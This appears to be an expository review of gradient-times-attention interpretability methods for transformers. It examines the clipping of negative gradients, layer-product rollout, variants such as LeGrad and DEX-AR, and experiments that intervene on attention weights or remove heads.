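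The method multiplies each gradient by the matching relevance score ($\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication), clips negative products to zero ($[\,\cdot\,]^+$), and averages over the heads. It then adds the identity matrix $I$ to account for the residual connection and multiplies the layers' matrices together, as rollout does with plain attention weights. The relevance map is the classification token's row of $C$, without the token's entry for itself. For ViT-Base this leaves 196 numbers, which the method arranges in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges to the size of the image.

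Since relevance can be negative, clipping in this method can keep entries with negative gradients and discard entries with positive ones. With a relevance of −0.1, a gradient of −2 gives a product of 0.2, which is kept, while a gradient of 2 gives −0.2, which is set to zero.

### The second method: gradient times attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves. If $A^{(\ell,h)}$ is the matrix of attention weights, the matrix for each layer becomes

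$$M^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left[G^{(\ell,h)} \odot A^{(\ell,h)}\right]^+$$

To compute the product across layers, the method starts with $C$ as the identity matrix and, for each layer from the input upwards, replaces $C$ with $C + M^{(\ell)}C$. This is the same multiplication as before, because $C + M^{(\ell)}C = (I + M^{(\ell)})C$. Attention weights are never negative, so this time clipping removes exactly the entries with negative gradients.

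The second method is much easier to apply because it needs only the attention weights and their gradients, while relevance propagation needs custom code for every type of layer. The two methods gave very similar results on an image classifier. The second method also handles models in which text attends to an image or an image attends to text. For those models, Chefer and colleagues rescale each row of the accumulated map to sum to 1, because multiplying by gradients makes its entries small compared with the fixed 1 that each position gets for its own content. For models with a single sequence, they leave the entries small, which considerably affects the layer product.

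The method is widely used. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (Cui and Fan, 2026), which calls the 2021 method GAE, lists applications to ultrasound scans, DNA sequencing data and fake audio, among others. PyHealth, a software library for medical prediction, offers it as a way to rank the diagnoses, procedures and medications in a patient's record by their influence on a prediction.

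### The reasons for clipping

Chefer and colleagues give only brief reasons. In the 2020 paper, they say they keep the positive products because these resemble positive relevance, and in the 2021 paper they cite the earlier one for removing negative contributions. This is a reasonable choice about what to display, since someone who asks what in a photograph made the model answer "dog" may only want to see the evidence for "dog".

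Chefer and colleagues criticise rollout for failing to separate positive from negative contributions, so that a token can get a high score when its contributions should have cancelled out. Setting each head's negative values to zero before averaging has a similar effect. If the products for a token are 3 in one head and −3 in another, their average is 0, but it becomes 1.5 when the −3 is set to zero.

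Clipping also had a precedent in *Grad-CAM* (2016), which produces class-specific heatmaps for convolutional networks, an older kind of image classifier. Its maps contain no negative values because they are meant to show features that raise the score of the chosen class. Grad-CAM treats a layer's output as a stack of feature maps, weights each one by its average gradient, adds them up, and only then clips the total. A feature that counts against the class can therefore cancel one that counts for it at the same place before clipping. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) give the same order for vision transformers in *LeGrad*. This precedent supports hiding regions whose net contribution is negative, but not clipping every head of every layer before combining them.

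A more practical reason is that the method multiplies layers together, and two negative values have a positive product. Suppose a patch has a value of −1, another position reads it in layer 1 with a weight of 0.5, and the classification token reads that position in layer 2, also with a weight of 0.5. If everything else is linear, the patch contributes −0.25 to the class score. Gradient times attention is correctly −0.25 in each layer, but multiplying the two values gives +0.0625, so the patch would wrongly appear to raise the class score.

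Clipping sets the product to zero, which is less misleading than a positive value. But the error comes from multiplying the layers. The gradient in layer 1 is negative, which is the right sign for the patch's effect on the class score, and multiplying it by a second negative number reverses that sign. Adding the layers would have kept it.

*Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021) sets negative values to zero for a different reason. Barkan and colleagues found that in BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads, many attention weights were close to zero and had negative gradients. The product of each such weight and its gradient was tiny, but the sum of these products over all heads and layers could outweigh the few large positive values that they wanted to keep.

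In one test, BERT classified IMDB film reviews with all but the 30% highest-ranked words masked. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.743 when the words were ranked by signed products and 0.949 when they were ranked by clipped products, compared with 0.957 on the full reviews. Clipping clearly helped here, at least for finding words that are sufficient for the correct answer.

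This isn't conclusive evidence for clipping, because another correction might have worked equally well. As the previous section showed, all the gradients in a row can share an arbitrary offset, and a negative offset could produce a similar pattern of many small negative products. Subtracting each row's attention-weighted average gradient would remove the offset without discarding everything below zero. Barkan and colleagues compared clipped and signed values, with and without the attention weights, but didn't test this subtraction.

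*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for models that answer questions about images, reports a newer comparison of maps with and without clipping. The maps were scored by how well they overlapped with the outlines of objects in photographs. With only the last layer's gradients, clipping raised the overlap from 24.54% to 33.05% for LLaVA, but by only about 2 percentage points for Florence-2 and 0.65 points for PaliGemma. With all layers, clipping raised LLaVA's overlap from 31.56% to 36.34%.

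This test can't show whether the discarded values were wrong. A map scores well if it fills the outline of the named object, but the model may also use parts of the background as evidence against that object. A map that correctly showed this evidence could score lower than one that omitted it.

### What clipping discards

Clipping most obviously discards information about tokens that count against the class. In the film-review example, it changes the −0.2 for "slow" to zero, as if the model had ignored the word, and the remaining values add up to 1.8, more than the class score of 1.6.

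This omission could be serious in medicine. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital, and one medication lowers the predicted risk. PyHealth returns only non-negative scores, so in an explanation of a high-risk prediction, this medication can at best appear irrelevant. If the gradients for its attention weights are positive in some heads, it may even appear to be a reason for the high risk.

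This second error is possible because clipping comes before averaging. The formula in the 2020 paper is ambiguous about the order, but Chefer and colleagues stated in 2021 that they remove negative contributions first. The table shows three made-up tokens, each attended to by two heads.

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Clip, then average | Average, then clip | Average with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
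| A | 3 | −3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −5 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Token C is the only one that supports the class on balance, but clipping first ranks A above it and gives B a positive score, even though B lowers the class score. More heads can make this worse. If a token's effect varies from head to head, clipping removes only its negative values, so its score partly measures that variation.

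Clipping also makes the map depend on the convention for value vectors. In the three-token example, this convention determined whether the second token kept a nonzero value. Each head has its own arbitrary offset of this kind. Subtracting the average gradient from each row removes the effect if the values are still signed, but not after clipping, because the negative values are lost.

Drawing the negative part as a second map would be an improvement and would need no extra computation, because the same backward pass produces both parts. Both maps would show 1.5 for token A, so readers could at least see that the heads disagree.

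### What the layer product computes

Even without clipping, the final map would be hard to interpret. For a model with two layers, multiplying out the formula gives

$$(I + M^{(2)})(I + M^{(1)}) = I + M^{(1)} + M^{(2)} + M^{(2)}M^{(1)}$$

The last term is supposed to follow information that moves from a patch to another position in layer 1 and then to the classification token in layer 2. But the gradients in $M^{(1)}$ already include the effect of layer 2, so multiplying by $M^{(2)}$ counts that effect twice.

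Multiplication makes more sense in ordinary rollout, because attention weights are shares. If a position takes half its content from a patch, and the classification token takes half its content from that position, then a quarter of the token's content comes from the patch. But the entries of $M$ are amounts of class score. Cui and Fan compare this with a model that predicts a length in metres. Each entry of $M^{(1)}$ and $M^{(2)}$ would also be in metres, but their product would be in square metres, so the formula would add metres to square metres.

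The mixture of units can change which patch ranks highest. For example, suppose patch P reaches the classification token directly, with an entry of 0.4. Patch Q reaches it only in two steps, each with an entry of 0.5, so Q's score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and P ranks higher. Doubling the model's final weight matrix doubles all the class scores and gradients, but the model still picks the same class for every image. P's score is then 0.8 and Q's is 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0, so Q ranks higher.

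A derivative of the class score with respect to anything inside the model would have doubled, and the ranking would have stayed the same. The map is therefore not the derivative of the class score with respect to any quantity, and it can't be a first-order estimate of how an intervention would change that score.

Such an estimate doesn't require multiplying layers. The signed values of gradient times attention in layer 1, summed over all heads and all positions that read a given patch, estimate how much the class score would drop if every head in that layer stopped reading the patch. For the patch with a value of −1 above, this gives the correct −0.25. The sum leaves out the content that stays at the patch's own position, where later layers read it.

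The effect of the multiplication depends on how large the entries are. Cui and Fan computed them for ViT-Base on 5,000 ImageNet images, which gave about 2.3 billion values after averaging over heads. The mean was 0.0000212, and only 1,066 values were 0.1 or higher. If every entry equaled the mean, the two-step terms, which are products of two entries, would add up to roughly 2% of the one-step terms. Cui and Fan also compared the full method with a plain sum of the $M$ matrices. When they removed patches in the order given by each map, the model's accuracy fell along nearly identical curves.

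For ViT-Base, the method is close to adding up the clipped gradient times attention in the classification token's row, layer by layer. An experiment in the 2020 paper is consistent with this, since performance dropped only moderately when Chefer and colleagues used the last layer alone.

As a result, the map mostly shows which positions the classification token read. It shows very little about where their content came from, which is what multiplying the layers is meant to trace. If products of entries hardly matter, it also hardly matters that two negative entries multiply to a positive one. That is therefore a weak reason for clipping in ViT-Base, where it would apply mainly to a few unusually large entries.

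Other models may behave differently. In DETR, a model that finds objects in images, Cui and Fan found 1,025 entries of 1 or more, out of 26.5 billion. They also built a three-layer toy model in which the balance between one-step terms and longer routes depends entirely on the scale of the input. With small inputs, the one-step terms for one patch totaled 0.047 and all the longer routes together totaled 0.001. With inputs thousands of times larger, the one-step terms totaled 472.5 and the longer routes about 4.8 million. It is therefore worth checking the size of the entries in a new model before relying on such a map.

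### Positive, complete and absolute gradients compared

In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (May 2026), Cui, Fan and Chen investigated why nearly everyone sets negative gradient values to zero. They kept the other steps of the 2021 method and compared three treatments of the gradient. The positive gradient has its negative values set to zero, the complete gradient keeps its signs, and the absolute gradient makes negative values positive. Most of the experiments used ViT-Base.

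Maps made with the absolute gradient covered the objects in a picture and left out the background, but they didn't distinguish one class from another. Cui, Fan and Chen conclude that the absolute gradient removes the classifier's influence and shows what the rest of the network attends to. That seems too strong, because the absolute gradient is still computed from the score of one class. A simpler explanation is that taking the absolute value makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, both animals affect the "zebra" score, but in opposite directions, which the absolute gradient doesn't show.

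The complete gradient worked well on pictures with objects of two classes, giving positive values to the target object and negative values to the other. It also produced less background noise than the clipped version, which often gave the other object some positive relevance. On pictures with only one object, the complete gradient did poorly. It covered only part of the object and sometimes highlighted the background. Cui, Fan and Chen suggest that these poor results may have led other researchers to abandon it.

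They explain this by a process they call attention transfer. Lowering the target class's score means moving attention away from that class's features, and the fastest way to do so is to move it towards features of other classes. If the picture contains a second object, attention can shift to that object. If it contains only one, the other 999 classes depend on the same region, and their combined effect gives a direction that is hard to interpret.

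To check this, they adjusted only the model's attention maps, in small steps following the gradient of the target class's score. In a picture with a zebra and an elephant, the positive values for "zebra" gradually moved from the zebra to the elephant. This fits the explanation for pictures with two objects. The explanation is less convincing for pictures with one object, because the target was the class score before the softmax, and the derivative of that score contains no term for the other 999 scores. Other classes can influence the derivative only indirectly, through what the network has learned. Arbitrary offsets in the gradients, or effects that cancel between heads, might also produce poor maps, and the experiments don't rule these out.

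Cui, Fan and Chen got better results when they added a rival class. When they placed a second object next to the first, the complete gradient covered the first object properly. They also replaced the class score with a comparison between two class scores, which shows what favours one class over the other within a single object.

In one of their examples, ImageNet labels a photograph of a bald eagle "kite", but the model answered "bald eagle". The comparison showed that the model treated the bird's white head as evidence for "kite", which makes no sense for a real kite. Cui, Fan and Chen then found many bald eagles among the training images for "kite". A clipped map for a single class would have been much less likely to reveal this, because the discovery depended on which features favoured one label over the other.

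Most of their evidence consists of example pictures, which readers have to judge by eye. The exception is a test on 5,000 ImageNet images, each joined to a picture of a zebra so that a competing class was always present. They masked patches in order of their scores and measured how often ViT-Base and ViT-Large still recognised the original object. The complete and positive gradients performed about equally when masking started with the highest scores. The complete gradient did clearly better when masking started with the lowest, because its lowest scores fell on the zebra, and masking the zebra first initially improved recognition of the original object.

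The zebra's negative score therefore correctly predicted the result of an intervention, which the clipped map could not have done. But the setup favours signed maps, since few ordinary photographs have a large competing object pasted onto them. The test also wasn't run on single-object pictures, where the complete gradient looked worst.

### Variants that drop the weight, the product or the clipping

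Some later methods avoid one of these problems but often introduce another. Grad-SAM still multiplies the clipped gradient by the attention, but averages the result over layers, heads and reading positions. Because it doesn't multiply layers together, doubling the class score doubles the map and leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. However, the average still counts the same information again in every layer it passes through, and assigns it to positions rather than to the original words.

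LeGrad uses only the clipped gradient, without the attention weight. For each layer, Bousselham and colleagues average the vectors at all positions, feed the average to the model's final classifier, and take the gradient of the resulting score with respect to that layer's attention weights only. They average the maps from all layers. This avoids the double counting because no gradient passes through later layers. However, the scores for intermediate layers are not the model's actual prediction, and the classifier may not have been trained to classify vectors from those layers.

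LeGrad also uses the gradient without the attention weight. Its map therefore shows where a little extra attention would raise the class score most, but it is a poor guide to which patches the model relied on. For example, LeGrad ranks a patch with an attention weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 5 above one with a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 4. In a linear model, setting the first weight to zero would lower the class score by 0.005, while setting the second to zero would lower it by 2.

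Still, one argument supports this choice. Raw attention maps often highlight attention sinks in the background, but Bousselham and colleagues point out that these patches get very small gradients, so they mostly disappear from LeGrad's maps.

DEX-AR applies a similar idea to models that write text about an image. For each head, it subtracts the largest gradient among the text tokens from the largest gradient among the image patches. If the result is positive, it becomes the head's weight in the map. Otherwise, the head is left out. Any offset shared by all the gradients in a row cancels in the subtraction. The offset also adds the same amount to every image patch, but this disappears when the method rescales the finished map to run from 0 to 1. So if DEX-AR keeps the signs of the gradients, its map for a generated word doesn't depend on the convention for value vectors. Clipping the gradients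 first gave better overlap with object outlines, but it makes the map depend on that convention again.

Gradient Rollout, which *BEE* (2024) describes, makes the opposite change to Grad-SAM's. It removes the clipping but still multiplies the layers. Contributions from different heads can then cancel as they should, but two negative entries in successive layers still multiply to a positive one. This matters little when the entries are as small as in ViT-Base, but it could matter a lot in a model with larger ones.

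*Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps both the clipping and the product but rescales each row of the clipped matrix to sum to 1. It also replaces the fixed identity matrix with a weight for the residual connection and one for attention, both calculated from gradients and activations. Rescaling turns amounts of class score back into shares, so multiplying the layers' matrices makes sense again and doubling the class score doesn't change the map. But a row whose entries hardly affect the prediction now has the same total as one whose entries affect it strongly.

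Finally, Cui and Fan propose using integrated gradients instead of gradients with respect to attention weights. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input, so they are less easily misled by a slope that is only valid locally. Cui and Fan compute them for each patch's vector at the input of every attention layer and add up the results, keeping their signs. This avoids both clipping and multiplication, though a patch's vector in a late layer may contain information from many other patches. They judge the method by how closely each layer's contributions add up to the model's output and report no test by intervention.

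## Experiments that change the attention weights

The most direct way to test the attention-weight gradient is to change some attention weights and check whether the gradient predicted the effect on the output. A thorough 2019 test did this with text classifiers simpler than a transformer. In most of these classifiers, the gradient was better than the size of the weights at identifying which weights mattered to the output. Experiments on newer language models have mostly changed the attention without computing its gradient, so they test the gradient only indirectly.

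### Removing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained six classifier designs on each of four datasets. The classifiers predicted the topic of a Yahoo Answers question or the rating that accompanied an IMDB, Amazon or Yelp review, from five or ten classes. In three of the designs, a single attention layer operates on all the words of a document. The other three first combine words into sentence vectors, and their final attention layer operates on those vectors.

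The designs also differ in their encoder, the part that mixes information between positions before the attention layer. Some use a recurrent network, which carries information along the whole sequence. Others use a convolution, which covers only a few neighbouring words, and the rest have no encoder. A linear classifier with a softmax follows the final attention layer.

Serrano and Smith removed a word or sentence by setting its weight in the final attention layer to zero and scaling up the other weights to sum to one. They then ran the classifier again. They rescaled the weights because the document's vector would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. Rescaling can change the size and even the sign of an effect (see the mathematical analysis).

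Removing one weight rarely changed the predicted class. In the sentence-level models with a recurrent encoder, removing the largest weight changed it for about 9–14% of documents, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one after another until the predicted class changed, and counted the removals. They compared four orders: random, and from highest to lowest by attention weight, by gradient, and by gradient times attention weight.

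The experiments ranked the attention weights by the gradient of the predicted class's probability. This gradient reflects how much each weight favours that class over its rivals, so the ranking suits a test of whether changing the weights changes the model's decision.

In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by gradient times attention often did slightly better than ordering by gradient alone. In the models without an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better, though gradient times attention often needed the fewest removals.

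Whichever order was used, changing the decision of the word-level models with recurrent encoders often required removing a large share of the words. Serrano and Smith suspect that the recurrent network spreads the evidence from a few words over many positions. Models with convolutional encoders needed fewer removals, and models with no encoder needed the fewest.

These results show that the gradient gave a better ranking than the attention weights, but not how close it came to the best possible one. Serrano and Smith didn't look for the smallest set of weights whose removal changes the decision, because trying every combination would have taken too long. For a linear classifier, however, there is a shortcut. Pick one rival class, and let $g_j$ be the gradient, with respect to $a_j$, of the predicted class's lead over that rival. If the classifier has no bias term, the lead after some removals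 and rescaling is

$$\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{kept}} a_j g_j}{\sum_{j\ \text{kept}} a_j}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the rival class overtakes when the numerator turns negative. Removing tokens in descending order of $a_j g_j$ achieves this with the fewest removals. (If there is a bias, each $g_j$ must first include the bias's contribution to the lead.) Repeating this for every rival class and taking the shortest result gives the smallest set.

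Ranking the attention weights by gradient times attention gives the best possible order when there are two classes and no bias, but only approximates it with five or ten classes, because the gradient averages over the other classes. The experiment is therefore an easy test for the gradient. In a transformer, dozens of nonlinear steps may follow an attention layer, so the same ranking is not guaranteed to work well.

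The experiment also provides little evidence about clipping, because these models have only one head in the layer tested. Setting negative values to zero would affect only the bottom of the ranking, and it couldn't cause the false positives that arise when each head is clipped before averaging.

### Shuffled and adversarial attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, also compared attention weights with gradients, but with respect to the input words. They blocked the path through the attention weights, so their gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. Their results are therefore evidence about raw attention and not directly about the attention-weight gradient.

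"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mostly studied models with one attention layer on top of an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. The tasks included classifying reviews, news and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper ranked the words by attention weight and by gradient, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ for the LSTM models ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately.

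The higher agreement in the simpler model is partly a result of the model's design. Each word in that model can affect the output only through its own position, so with attention held fixed, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word's content.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights. For each input, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and left the encoder's vectors unchanged. The median change in the output was often small, even when one word had a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative film review, which the model gave a 0.01 probability of being positive, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" without changing that probability. The clearest exception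 was hospital records of patients with diabetes, in which a few words reveal the diagnosis, and changing the attention did change the output.

The mathematical analysis helps explain these results. If the output step is linear and every position has the same gradient, moving attention between positions doesn't change the score.

Something close to this may happen in recurrent models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a finding by Mohankumar and colleagues that an LSTM's vectors at different positions were very similar. Similar vectors have similar gradients, so gradient times attention is roughly a constant multiple of the attention weight. The map would then highlight the same words as the raw attention map, even though shifting attention away from those words would barely change the score.

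Another possible reason is that Jain and Wallace measured changes in probability. If the probability is 0.01, the class score can fall by any amount without moving the probability by more than 0.01. Some alternative weights may therefore have counted as equivalent even though they changed the class score substantially.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights using components trained jointly with the rest of the model, but the search chooses weights without using those components. The search also has too much freedom, since an average IMDB review in the data has 179 tokens, which gives it 179 weights to adjust to reproduce a single output.

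Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to find alternative attention weights by training whole models that made the same predictions as the original but attended to different words. This worked on four datasets, though the attention patterns differed less from the originals than those from Jain and Wallace's search. They then tested whether the new weights helped a much simpler model, which processes each word separately and combines the words using weights supplied from outside.

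| Weights supplied to the simple model | F1 score on IMDB | F1 score on diabetes records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| From the original LSTM model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original model's weights contain information about which words matter. On IMDB, guidance from the alternative weights gave worse results than no guidance. On a fourth dataset, about anemia, the two sets of weights did equally well.

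Some of the tasks were also poorly suited to the question, because we can't learn much about attention-based explanations by changing the weights of a model that hardly needs attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a model to give all positions equal attention, its F1 score on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. By contrast, Bastings and Filippova note that equal weights make translation models substantially worse.

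Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights also applies to the attention-weight gradient, which treats each weight as independently adjustable. But their retrained models show which other models could make the same predictions, not how one trained model responds to changes in its attention weights, which is what the gradient describes. The relevant test of the gradient is therefore to overwrite the trained model's attention weights, even though the model would never produce the new weights itself.

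### Whether attention can be a cause at all

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) draw on the philosophy of science to argue that attention layers over text can't provide causal explanations at all. As Bastings and Filippova summarise the argument, a causal explanation presupposes a surgical intervention, and nobody can intervene on attention in a deep network while keeping all the other variables the same.

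The usual reply is that neural networks are easier to intervene on than most systems. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, treats a network's computation as a complete causal graph whose variables include components such as attention heads. Software can overwrite an attention weight without changing the input, queries, keys or value vectors. Activations in later layers will change, but those changes are part of the weight's effect, and nothing could count as a cause if everything downstream of it had to stay fixed.

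An experimenter can intervene on attention weights even though the softmax makes the weights in each row sum to one. They can overwrite one weight and leave the others unchanged, or rescale the whole row, as Serrano and Smith did. Both changes are well defined and have measurable effects.

The reply seems right about attention weights, but the objection still applies to claims about words. Replacing a word changes more than the attention it gets, so an experiment that overwrites only the attention weight can't show the word's effect.

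### Averaging the gradient over a range of weights

A gradient at the model's actual attention weights can miss large effects if the model is saturated there. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, address this with integrated gradients. They scale all the attention weights in a layer from zero up to their actual values, average the gradient along the way, and multiply the average by the actual weight. If $A$ stands for all the attention weights in the layer and $F$ for the model's output, the score for one weight is

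$$a_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial a_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction that multiplies the model's actual attention weights, and the derivative is taken at the scaled weights. In practice, Hao and colleagues average the gradient over 20 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$.

The three-token example from the mathematical analysis shows the problem this fixes. The head's output was 2.7, and the products of gradient and attention were 2.0, 0.9 and −0.2. Suppose a later unit caps this output at 1. The unit is then saturated, so all three gradients are zero and the plain method gives every token a score of zero. But as the weights grow from zero, the unit responds until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.37, so the integrated scores are about 0.37 times the original products.

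| Token | Gradient times attention | Integrated gradients | Drop when only this weight is set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 0.74 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |

The integrated scores sum to 1, which is the difference between the actual output and the output with all of the layer's attention weights set to zero. Integrated gradients in general sum to the difference in output, and this is their main advantage. But the individual scores still don't predict the effect of setting a single weight to zero, because the remaining tokens can keep the unit saturated.

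The method also relies on states that the model never enters. Halfway along the path, each row of attention weights sums to 0.5, which a softmax can't produce. At the start, the weights are all zero, so the heads pass on no information and only the residual connection carries it forward. Later layers may respond to these states in ways that have little to do with their normal operation, and the average includes those responses.

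The starting point isn't neutral either. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) points out that other heads and the residual pathways generally stay active, so the output at the starting point can differ from one input to the next. Scores for different inputs can therefore measure changes from different baselines. The scores also depend on the convention for value vectors, because the output bias cancels a constant added to every value vector when the weights have their actual values, but not when they are halved.

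Hao and colleagues tested the method on BERT. Their scores were low for the separator token that marks the end of a sentence, although it received a lot of attention. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the two highest-scoring heads from every layer, and fell less when they removed the heads with the highest average attention. Because they removed whole heads, this experiment doesn't verify the scores for individual pairs of words.

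They also used the highest-scoring pairs to build short word patterns and added them to new inputs. In a task that asks whether a premise implies a second sentence, adding one pattern lowered accuracy from 82.87% to 0.8% on the examples whose correct answer was "yes". The highest-scoring pairs evidently included words that strongly influence the model, at least when added to inputs they didn't come from.

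### Ranking whole heads

Gradients can also estimate the effect of removing an entire head. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that a large percentage of a trained model's heads could be removed without much effect on its performance, and that some layers could manage with only one. To decide which heads to remove, they used a gradient-based score that Hao and colleagues give as

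$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \sum_{i,j} a_{ij} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}} \right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over examples. The sum is gradient times attention for the whole head. Since the head's output is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, the sum also equals $\sum_i o_i \cdot \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial o_i$, the rate at which the loss changes as one scales the head's entire output up or down. It is therefore a first-order estimate of what switching off the head would do. Positive and negative contributions cancel within the head, as they should for this purpose, and the absolute value comes only afterwards.

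Hao and colleagues compared this score with their own and with a ranking based on how much accuracy fell when they removed each head separately. They calculated all three on 200 examples, then removed heads in order from least to most important. The two gradient-based rankings gave broadly similar results, but with only 10% of heads left on MNLI, a task with three possible answers, the model kept an accuracy of about 60% with integrated gradients and about 40% with Michel and colleagues' score. The difference may not be due to integration alone, because Hao and colleagues score a head by its highest single value instead of a sum.

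Ranking heads by the effect of removing them did much worse than ranking them by integrated gradients. This may be because heads can be redundant, so that removing one does nothing while another does the same job, but removing both greatly reduces accuracy. With 200 examples, accuracy also moves only in steps of half a percentage point, so many heads probably tied. An intervention is reliable evidence about the effect of the change tested, but it doesn't necessarily predict the effect of a larger one.

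*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports an error in existing code for removing a head from GPT-2. The code set a head-sized slice of the attention block's final output to zero, but by then the model has already multiplied the heads' outputs by a matrix that mixes them, so the slice doesn't correspond to any one head. The code should have zeroed the head's output before the mixing. A gradient could appear to fail a test with this error because the test removed the wrong thing.

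### Moving attention in newer transformers

A close test of gradient times attention in a transformer would set one word's attention to another to zero, without rescaling the other weights, and compare the resulting change in output with the predicted change. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) uses this kind of intervention to block a word's attention, in every head of a chosen layer, to the word that indicates whether the sentence needs a singular or a plural. Summing gradient times attention over the same heads would predict the effect of this intervention. But recent studies have generally tested the broader question of whether behaviour changes when attention does.

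Changing the attention weights sometimes clearly changes a model's predictions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) replaced every head's attention pattern with equal weights, in transformers that could generalise from their training data in different ways. On unfamiliar inputs, this made models with one type of head less likely to follow a rule about nested structure, and models with another type more likely to follow it. Using each head's average pattern instead gave the same result, so the effect didn't depend on one particular artificial pattern. Changing one head at a time had similar but generally weaker effects.

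In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made text-generating language models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They suspected that these tokens help a model carry information across a clause. Their method adds a fixed number, up to 2, to the tokens' attention scores in every head and layer before the softmax, so the weights still sum to one.

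At a distance of five tokens, the average attention to these words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The change did not significantly improve GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though this result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words matter because of the information stored at their positions, not because of how much attention they get. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. They measured the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The measured shift is also surprisingly small. In a single head, adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the addition. Unless the favoured words already held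 around 80% of the attention, their weights should have risen by more than 24%. The paper also reports the outcome as a change in "degradation", which it elsewhere defines as the fall in attention with distance, so it is hard to judge how much the models' predictions changed.

Even a clear null result would not be evidence against the gradient. Because of the softmax, raising a token's score helps the prediction only if the token's gradient is above the weighted average for its row. Adding the same number to the scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks will raise some tokens with above-average gradients and some with below-average ones, and the effects may cancel. Dangal and Shakya could have checked for this by computing gradients, but they didn't.

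They also compare models by how well they retrieve a fact from earlier in the text, and argue that the results contradict what one would predict from attention. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above all the distractors in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. But attention also falls less with distance in OPT-1.3B, the better retriever, as one would expect if attention mattered. A comparison of only two models can't establish whether attention affects retrieval.

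In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tried to find which earlier steps in a model's written reasoning led to a later step. Their main method deletes each earlier step in turn, runs the model again, and records how much less likely the later step becomes. They also tested whether changing attention could replace deletion and use less compute. This version sets the attention weights on a step's tokens to zero in one layer, then sends the result through a short network to the output, skipping most of the model.

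One experiment compared rankings of reasoning steps by deleting the highest-ranked steps, up to 20% of the total, and measuring the fall in a later step's log probability. On school mathematics problems, the attention-based rankings scored 35–51% as high as the rankings from deletion across four reasoning models, even with the best choice of layer and network. Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks a whole sentence, scored 84–97% as high.

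The comparison favours deletion, because the final test also deletes text. The short network may also account for part of the gap, though training it further helped in only one of the four models. But we should expect a large gap from an intervention in a single layer, because the model can still use the step's content through other layers and positions.

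## Experiments that remove or replace words and image patches

The attention-weight gradient accounts for only some of the effects of removing or replacing part of the input, so a map built from it could fail a test that does this even if every derivative is correct. On image classifiers, these maps have ranked patches better than attention alone, though only a modest share of the improvement comes from the gradient. For single words, the sign of gradient times attention is nearly always right in shallow models but wrong much more often in transformers. There is less evidence on language models that write text, because most recent experiments on them use gradients with respect to the input words instead of the attention weights.

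### Masking an image from most to least relevant

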